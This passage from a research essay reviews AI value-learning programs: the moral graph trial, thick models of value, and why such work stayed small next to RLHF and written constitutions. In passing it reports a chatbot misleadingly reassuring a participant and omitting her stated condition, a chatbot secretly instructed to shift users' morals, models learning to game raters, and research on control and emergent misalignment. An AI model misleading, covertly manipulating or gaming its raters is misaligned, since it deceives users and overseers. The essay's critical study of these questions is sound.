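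For comparison, two other representative groups of 300 Americans used Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. One group helped "pick rules for our AI chatbot", repeating an exercise that Anthropic had used to write principles for a model. The other discussed the abortion question, starting from 25 replies that people in the main trial had given to the chatbot. The moral graph scored higher than Pol.is on every relevant survey question.

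The methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why. People in the main trial talked one-on-one with a chatbot and saw it turn their words into a thoughtful summary, and they might have liked that experience regardless of how the summary was used. A third group that had the same interview and then simply voted on the cards would have shown how much the graph itself contributed.

### Agreement between parties, and people with experience

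Republicans and Democrats described slightly different values to the chatbot. The institute searched the data for cases where a Republican had chosen one value, a Democrat had chosen another, and both had judged a third to be wiser, and its report describes many. Of the 71 possible links that had enough votes to consider at that stage, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. The agreement was about how ChatGPT should respond, and the participants still disagreed about abortion.

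These cases show that people from opposing parties can agree on which value is wiser, but they don't show how often the parties as a whole agree. With three stories each, 500 people make 1,500 judgements, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links and fewer from either party. A larger trial could measure how far Republicans and Democrats agree on each link.

The finding about direct experience comes from 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. As more votes came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its position by direct votes got slightly worse. The algorithm had no data on who had relevant experience, so this is some evidence that the graph can be used to identify expertise without such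 data.

But this is one card in one case, and most conversations with experienced participants led to other values. The finding would be stronger if people without this experience rarely wrote the same card. Otherwise, the card's rise might reflect what participants in general believed.

### How much did the chatbot shape the answers?

Klingefjord and colleagues include the full interview with the participant whose first reply was the most ideological. She wrote that an abortion would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and was frightened. The chatbot then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs.

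She accepted this for Christians but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When it asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

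The card in the transcript does not include her condition. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide one model for everyone. The institute presents cards like this as the value beneath an ideological position, but here the chatbot left out something the participant considered essential. For some believers, obeying a religious law is part of living well rather than a means to something else, so an interviewer that looks for a more widely acceptable reason may miss what they value.

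A chatbot can affect people's answers even when it is instructed to stay neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice about real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the readers, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to relations with others, a difference of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. But in Moral Graph Elicitation people approve their cards during the conversation, so even a brief shift could have a lasting effect on the graph.

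Surveys of how people felt might not detect this. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues gave 53 people a chatbot secretly instructed to change their moral judgements. When it argued for stricter standards, their average rating of an act's immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral subjects. The institute's chatbot had no such instructions, so the study shows only that people can fail to notice this kind of influence.

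The stories are a more direct concern, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Some of the agreement in the trial may therefore come from how well the stories were told. Researchers could test this by writing two stories about the same pair of values, one for a move in each direction, and showing each story to half of the participants. If both groups said that the person had become wiser, the link would reflect the story and not the values.

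Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could introduce bias and that a convincing story might sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. They also note that participants could edit their cards, and that 95% felt well represented by their card after duplicates were merged. This makes serious misunderstandings less likely, but the model could still have influenced participants in subtle ways they didn't notice.

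### Feeling represented is not being right

People can feel that an AI understands them even when it does so only roughly. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied 20 people who had exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the AI's predictions of their answers to a values questionnaire were only moderately accurate. It overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. A similar bias in GPT-4 would matter for the moral graph. For example, the winning card among the religious values was about a user's personal relationship with their faith and their own conscience.

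A detailed interview can also fail to show how someone will choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. A language model correctly predicted 40.0% of the answers with the interviews and 39.2% without them. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone was correct 40.7% of the time. These interviews covered people's lives in general, while the institute's chatbot asks about one specific case. A similar test of values cards would still be useful. Researchers could ask participants to choose between several answers to the girl's question, then check whether their cards predicted their choices.

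Even a card that describes someone's values perfectly might describe bad values. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that moral learning doesn't need an ultimate standard. On Taylor's view, people can recognise a move from one value to another as an improvement without agreeing on what makes anything good. But a majority can still be wrong about which moves are improvements, and the only way to discover this with the graph is to ask more people.

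Klingefjord and colleagues also limited the trial to people living in one country because of the cost, and they do not know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. The institute planned a global trial with 100 cases instead of three, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000.

For a very capable AI, the graph would need to cover situations that nobody has faced. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that it may do poorly there. They hope that a superintelligent AI could add new values and links, and that people could check each one. The institute's report sets three conditions for this:

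- The AI must not be able to make an arbitrary change of values sound wise.
- People must still be able to follow its reasoning.
- A long series of sensible steps must not end somewhere bizarre.

The trial provides little evidence on any of these. Participants accepted values one step wiser than their own, but PageRank relies on such judgements also holding over longer chains, like the one in Armstrong's example of becoming more compassionate in steps.

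### Has anyone trained a model on one?

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model in the trial, but they proposed a training method similar to RLHF. A model would write several answers to a question, and a program would identify the context and look up the leading card for it. A person or another model would then score each answer by how well it followed the card.

They argue that this would reduce the danger of strong optimisation, because the cards are closer to what people really care about and each applies only in its own context. Limiting each card to its own context is a real advantage over having a single goal that applies everywhere. But within each context, the model would still be optimised for a high score, so it could learn to write answers that look attentive to a rater, as already happens with RLHF. The cards also describe what a person would pay attention to, and a chatbot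 may not be able to do the same. For example, under the card about curiosity, ChatGPT is supposed to notice when the user's eyes light up.

The participants had judged only the process. The institute expected their satisfaction to fall once a graph had real consequences that some people disliked. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a new, larger graph and expected to know soon whether users would prefer the model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord lists $5,550 raised to produce synthetic data and train an open-source model. A project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a large synthetic moral graph for the same purpose.

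In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model trained on conversations that a language model wrote. For each question, the language model identified what would be important to pay attention to, then wrote an answer. WiseLLama labels parts of its answers with considerations of this kind. For example, it might suggest extreme sports to someone looking for forbidden thrills, and label the suggestion with the feeling of being fully alive.

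The model's documentation does not mention the 500-person graph or include any test results. WiseLLama's examples came from a language model's reasoning, so it is an experiment with attentional policies but not with the collective judgement that was meant to make the graph legitimate. By late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the trial or a test of a model trained on its graph.

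### Thick models of value

The institute's founders later applied the same idea to companies, markets and governments. In June 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed "market intermediaries", AI systems that would negotiate contracts for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved people's lives. In December, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) made this proposal part of a broader programme. Its co-authors include Klingefjord, Lowe, Franklin and Gabriel.

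They argue that an AI can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because institutions distort what people value. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally revenue for investors. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to share a description of values that survives these steps. They compare three kinds:

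| | Preferences | Values as text | Thick models of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Which options people choose | Any statement of what matters | Values and norms in a form that limits what can count as one |
| Examples | RLHF, recommendation systems that maximise engagement | Written principles for a model | Values cards, models of which rules people could justify to each other |
| Main weakness | Addiction and social pressure look the same as values | The meaning and priority of each statement are unclear | Mostly theory, with few working examples |

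Suppose a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. The student's preference shows only that they want the answers. An instruction to be helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. A thick model would also describe how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity, which would give the AI a reason to choose one of these responses.

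Edelman and colleagues say that thick models limit the form of values but not their content, as grammar limits how people speak but not what they say. The interview about abortion suggests that form and content are harder to separate than this. A participant who values obeying a rule has to express that value as something to pay attention to, and may lose part of it.

Values cards are also text, so a language model still has to interpret them. The moral graph adds information about which card applies in which context, and who judged it wiser. This helps in choosing between principles but does not settle what "genuine curiosity" looks like in a particular conversation. The comparison in the table is an argument by people who developed one of the three options, and no one has yet tested the three against each other. Edelman and colleagues also leave open whether Moral Graph Elicitation works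 with larger and more diverse populations.

A related method tests one part of the argument, that people's reasons contain information missing from their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the chatbot's possible replies politely ask what this means. A rater preferred the longer one because they thought the shorter one sounded dismissive in asking the user to speak English. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater liked detail.

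Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn thousands of such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into a short list of principles. Participants preferred this list to one inferred from choices alone, both for their own use and for AI in general. Unlike a moral graph, the list has no links to show which principle is wiser in which context. Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each list, a step the 500-person trial had left out. The model trained on the preferred list emphasized ethics and safety more in its answers, but the two models had similar benchmark scores.

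## Why did these programs stay small?

Probably no more than a few dozen people have worked on these programs at any one time. In 2022 that was a sizable share of a small field. The programs then stayed about the same size or shrank, while hundreds of people went to work on RLHF and the inner workings of language models.

### People, papers and money

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) that Aligned AI had two to five researchers and CHAI had about 20 full-time staff. CHAI was nearly as large as DeepMind's alignment teams, which had 20 to 25 people, while OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers. But CHAI's staff also studied many things besides assistance games, such as how modular neural networks are.

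The "Shallow review", a yearly list that began in 2023, is meant to cover all technical work on AI safety. Gavin Leech wrote the first edition, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was the second. The table shows estimates of full-time staff from 2022 and from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the review. A dash means there was no separate estimate.

| Program | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
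|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | About 20 (all of CHAI) | – | 10 or more, including other reward learning | – |
| Concept extrapolation | 2 to 5 | About 4 | – | – |
| Kosoy's agenda | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| QACI | – | About 3 | 1 to 10 | – |
| RLHF and similar methods | – | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 500 |

Concept extrapolation had its own entry in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2025.

The 2025 entry called *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists five papers. Only two have "assistance games" in their titles, and two others are the studies of empowerment, which avoid learning what people want. A more generous count would add six papers on Kosoy's agenda and eight in the category that includes Full-Stack Alignment, for a total of 19. The same edition lists 44 papers on sparse coding, which splits a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and 33 on other ways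 of reverse engineering networks.

All these figures are rough. Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on their survey and knew little about most academic work. The Shallow reviews took about an hour per entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Leech expected the 2023 edition to contain more than ten mistakes, and a commenter from the company AE Studio complained that the 2025 edition listed three of the company's works under invented titles. The categories also changed between editions. Assistance games shared an entry with reward learning in 2024, but by 2025 some work on reward learning had a separate heading. A change from two people to three therefore means very little, but such errors could hardly make a field of 1,000 people look like a field of ten.

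Funding figures are even less complete. Leech lists $12.2 million for CHAI in 2021, mostly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). This was more than twice the $5.3 million listed for Redwood Research, another well-known safety organisation, in 2022. QACI had at least $438,000. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which hoped to automate alignment research, had about $100 million in computing power alone. The 2024 edition lists only $123,000 in announced grants for Kosoy's agenda and "more than $1,500" for assistance games and reward learning, so most of the funding was evidently not public. Lack of money may have limited the independent researchers, but it is a poor explanation for CHAI's small size.

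Small programs are also common in alignment. The 2025 edition lists most theoretical agendas as having between one and ten people, including many that have nothing to do with human values. Leech's 2023 claim that the field's active agendas had changed completely in five years was an exaggeration, since CHAI worked on assistance games throughout, but it suggests that lasting this long was unusual. It is harder to explain why ambitious value learning programs gained so little from the field's growth after 2022.

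### A cheaper substitute

One explanation is that developers found an easier way to make AI systems behave well. If so, the older programs should have declined once that method worked in products, and developers should have used it for the jobs that value learning was meant to do.

RLHF fits this description quite well. A company can pay people to compare answers without first building a theory of human irrationality or solving an assistance game, which is hard to compute. The 2024 Shallow review calls RLHF one of the "industrialised forms" of reward learning. Most of the 1,000 or more people working on RLHF were at AI companies, where they worked on the final stages of training.

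RLHF can explain why companies did not adopt the older programs later, but not why so few people were working on them to begin with. Aligned AI was already tiny when Larsen and Lifland did their survey, which was before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many researchers had also turned away from ambitious value learning because of the arguments of 2018, before RLHF had produced a successful chatbot.

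Developers then added written descriptions of how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and says that it plays a crucial role in training them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, but sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

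OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation.

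A document that describes how a model should behave is easy to change. If a company decides that its model is too blunt with people who are grieving, it can rewrite a paragraph, generate new examples and train on them. A value learner would need new evidence about grieving people and a model of how their words relate to their wishes. The company can also choose the values itself, so it does not have to work out how to combine the preferences of millions of users.

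However, the documents leave some of the original problem to the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions and preferences. A model that follows this guidance infers what people want from what they say and do. It still needs assumptions about how people express their wishes, but it learns them mostly implicitly, from its training data.

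Written values can also be ambiguous in the cases where they matter most. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples have the same weakness as the training photos of lions in deserts, because they do not show what OpenAI wants when those considerations conflict.

Companies therefore had a substitute that was good enough for products they could sell, which probably explains much of their lack of interest. It is much less clear that it would be good enough for an AI whose mistakes people could not correct.

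### Models that already seem to know our values

A natural worry in 2018 was that an AI would not know what people meant. The boat that kept circling and crashing to collect points had no information about what its designers wanted except the score. A modern language model can easily tell from a description of the game that the designers didn't want this. If AI systems learn human values by reading, a special program to teach those values seems less necessary.

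In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the researcher Matthew Barnett treats GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour as evidence that alignment, like many other properties of machine learning models, generalises well to new situations. He accepts that GPT-4 could be lying about its motives, or could understand morality without caring about it, but finds these possibilities less plausible. He also accepts that smarter AIs might be harder to align, but he is optimistic, partly because it is usually easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it.

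Human writing could help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. People often describe their own mistakes, for example by writing that they ate too much and wish they had stopped. A model trained on such sentences can learn which behaviour people tend to regret. This approach still relies on the assumption that people usually mean what they write, but people assume this about each other too.

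Studies by Yun and colleagues and by Su and colleagues suggest that it is easier to know what people generally value than what a particular person values. Ambitious value learning also has to cover situations that nobody has written about. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary moral judgements, where training data is plentiful, than for the unfamiliar choices that led Armstrong to study concept extrapolation.

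If researchers had come to think that models already know enough about human values, we would expect them to study what models do with this knowledge, and to some extent they have. The 2025 Shallow review lists 14 papers on models' own values and preferences, and 17 on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. But researchers would have shifted in the same direction if they had become more worried about models' motives, so these numbers don't show how many agreed with Barnett.

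### The fear that training would not instil the right goal

Larsen and Lifland's main objection to both CHAI and Aligned AI was that knowing the right goal would not be enough. Larsen thought there was about a 95% chance that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would lead to AI with human-level general intelligence. He thought the hard part with such systems would be getting them to try to maximise a person's reward at all. An assistance game assumes that the assistant already does this. Lifland put the chance at over 80%. His understanding was that Russell and others mainly expected assistance games to help if deep learning turned out not to be enough to reach human-level AI.

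Some agents trained on CoinRun learned to go right and ignore the coin, even though their reward function contained no mistake. A more accurate account of what the designers wanted would therefore not have prevented this.

Larsen liked that Aligned AI was working on situations unlike the training data, which he saw as a fundamental difficulty of alignment. He could see how its method might help an AI that explicitly searched for high-scoring actions, but not how it would help with a neural network trained end to end. Even a correct extension of human goals would not by itself make a trained network pursue them. The ACE agent had to retrain with its new reward function, and nothing guaranteed that it would learn the right goal the second time.

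These are the opinions of two people, who warned that they might easily change their minds. But Larsen was then in SERI MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, so the survey also shows how the older programs looked to someone deciding what to work on, and a quickly growing field depends on such decisions.

Later research mostly went the way this explanation predicts. By 2025 there was a lot of work on reading networks' internal activity, and the Shallow review listed 22 papers on control, which aims to get useful work safely from an AI that might be trying to cause harm. Neither approach requires a complete account of human values.

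Developers, by contrast, went on using RLHF heavily, although it also relies on rewards. Researchers' doubts therefore explain their own choice of topics better than they explain companies' decisions. OpenAI's experience gives some support to those doubts, since the company evidently found it easier to write down the desired behaviour than to train models to follow it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that the company was looking for training methods to help them absorb its principles.

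The objection gave researchers a reason to put off deciding what goal to give an AI. It does not remove the need for value learning, because someone who could give an AI any goal would still have to choose one.

### Few results that others could use

RLHF was also easier to experiment with. Anyone with a language model and some raters could try it, see whether the answers improved, and adjust the method. The older programs gave other researchers much less to work with. AssistanceZero came only in 2025, outsiders could not rebuild Aligned AI's algorithm, nobody could run MetaEthical.AI or QACI, and nobody had published a test of a model trained on the moral graph.

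If the lack of a convincing test on a leading model was an important reason these programs stayed small, such a test should attract more people. None of the programs has provided one, so this prediction remains untested. CollabLLM comes closest, but its improvements on coding tasks were small.

Despite the lack of such results, some funders were willing to pay for mathematics that might become useful later. By 2025 Kosoy's agenda had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, the UK's AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. But the agenda still had only about three people working on it, and this kind of work requires skills that few researchers have.

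Small programs can also struggle to produce the results that would help them grow. Training and testing leading models requires computing power and access to the models, which large companies mostly control. Those companies already had RLHF, so they had little reason to use either for a method that had worked only in games.

### Where the people went

The programs also depended on a few people, some of whom changed jobs. Shah, who wrote much of the 2018 case against ambitious value learning, went from CHAI to DeepMind. Anca Dragan, who helped develop assistance games at Berkeley, joined the same lab after it became Google DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed in 2024.

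There is only weak evidence that the programs shrank soon after these changes, as they should have if the changes were a major cause. Armstrong had already left the Future of Humanity Institute to start Aligned AI, so the institute's closure cannot explain why concept extrapolation stayed small. MIRI, which had supported Kosoy, later turned to policy, and the 2024 Shallow review lists MIRI's theoretical research program as inactive. But Kosoy found other funders, and the estimated size of her agenda did not fall.

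Dragan's move did not end Berkeley's work either. She is an author of three of the five papers in the 2025 entry on assistance games, including AssistanceZero. Russell is an author of two, and only one paper has neither of them as an author. The work still depended heavily on the same two senior researchers and their students and colleagues.

People joined these programs as well as leaving them. Lowe, one of the three researchers behind the moral graph, kept working on it after leaving OpenAI. Job changes look more like a result of where the opportunities were than a separate reason the programs stayed small.

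### Did the ideas spread under other names?

Counts of people and papers would understate the growth of an idea so widely adopted that researchers stopped treating it as a separate program. The 2024 Shallow review, for example, lists the main paper on the moral graph under RLHF and similar methods. Someone who considers RLHF a form of value learning could say that the field grew enormously under a different name.

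According to 凤凰网, OpenAI wants its models to understand what users, developers and the company intend, instead of following instructions literally. Assistance games had the same purpose. The Model Spec's aim of strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves resembles the research on empowerment. CollabLLM asks questions for much the same reason as an assistant in an assistance game does.

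But similarity is weak evidence of influence. Anyone who builds a chatbot will soon notice that people leave things out of their requests, and asking clarifying questions is an obvious response. Even Wu and colleagues do not describe CollabLLM as an assistance game.

Funding and people gave these programs' ideas a way to reach leading AI companies. OpenAI paid for the moral graph trial. Joe Carlsmith, who co-led the writing of Claude's constitution, also wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which deals with the same problem as concept extrapolation. Shah and Dragan took their knowledge of assistance games to Google DeepMind. None of these connections shows that the companies' models work differently as a result.

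The companies' methods still differ from the original programs. An assistant in an assistance game works out for itself when to defer, whereas OpenAI writes a chain of command that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, and trains models to follow it. Claude's constitution also starts from values that Anthropic chose. Neither company infers its models' basic values from human behaviour, as IRL would, or builds them from the comparisons in people's minds, as Armstrong proposed.

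The case for hidden success is therefore fairly good if value learning means getting AI systems to work out what their users want, but weaker if it means the ambitious version. OpenAI now wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations, which sounds much like Armstrong's goal, but it also wants people to oversee the models throughout. If a model applies a value badly in a new situation, its developers are supposed to notice and correct it, so the model's account of human values does not have to be safe without human oversight.
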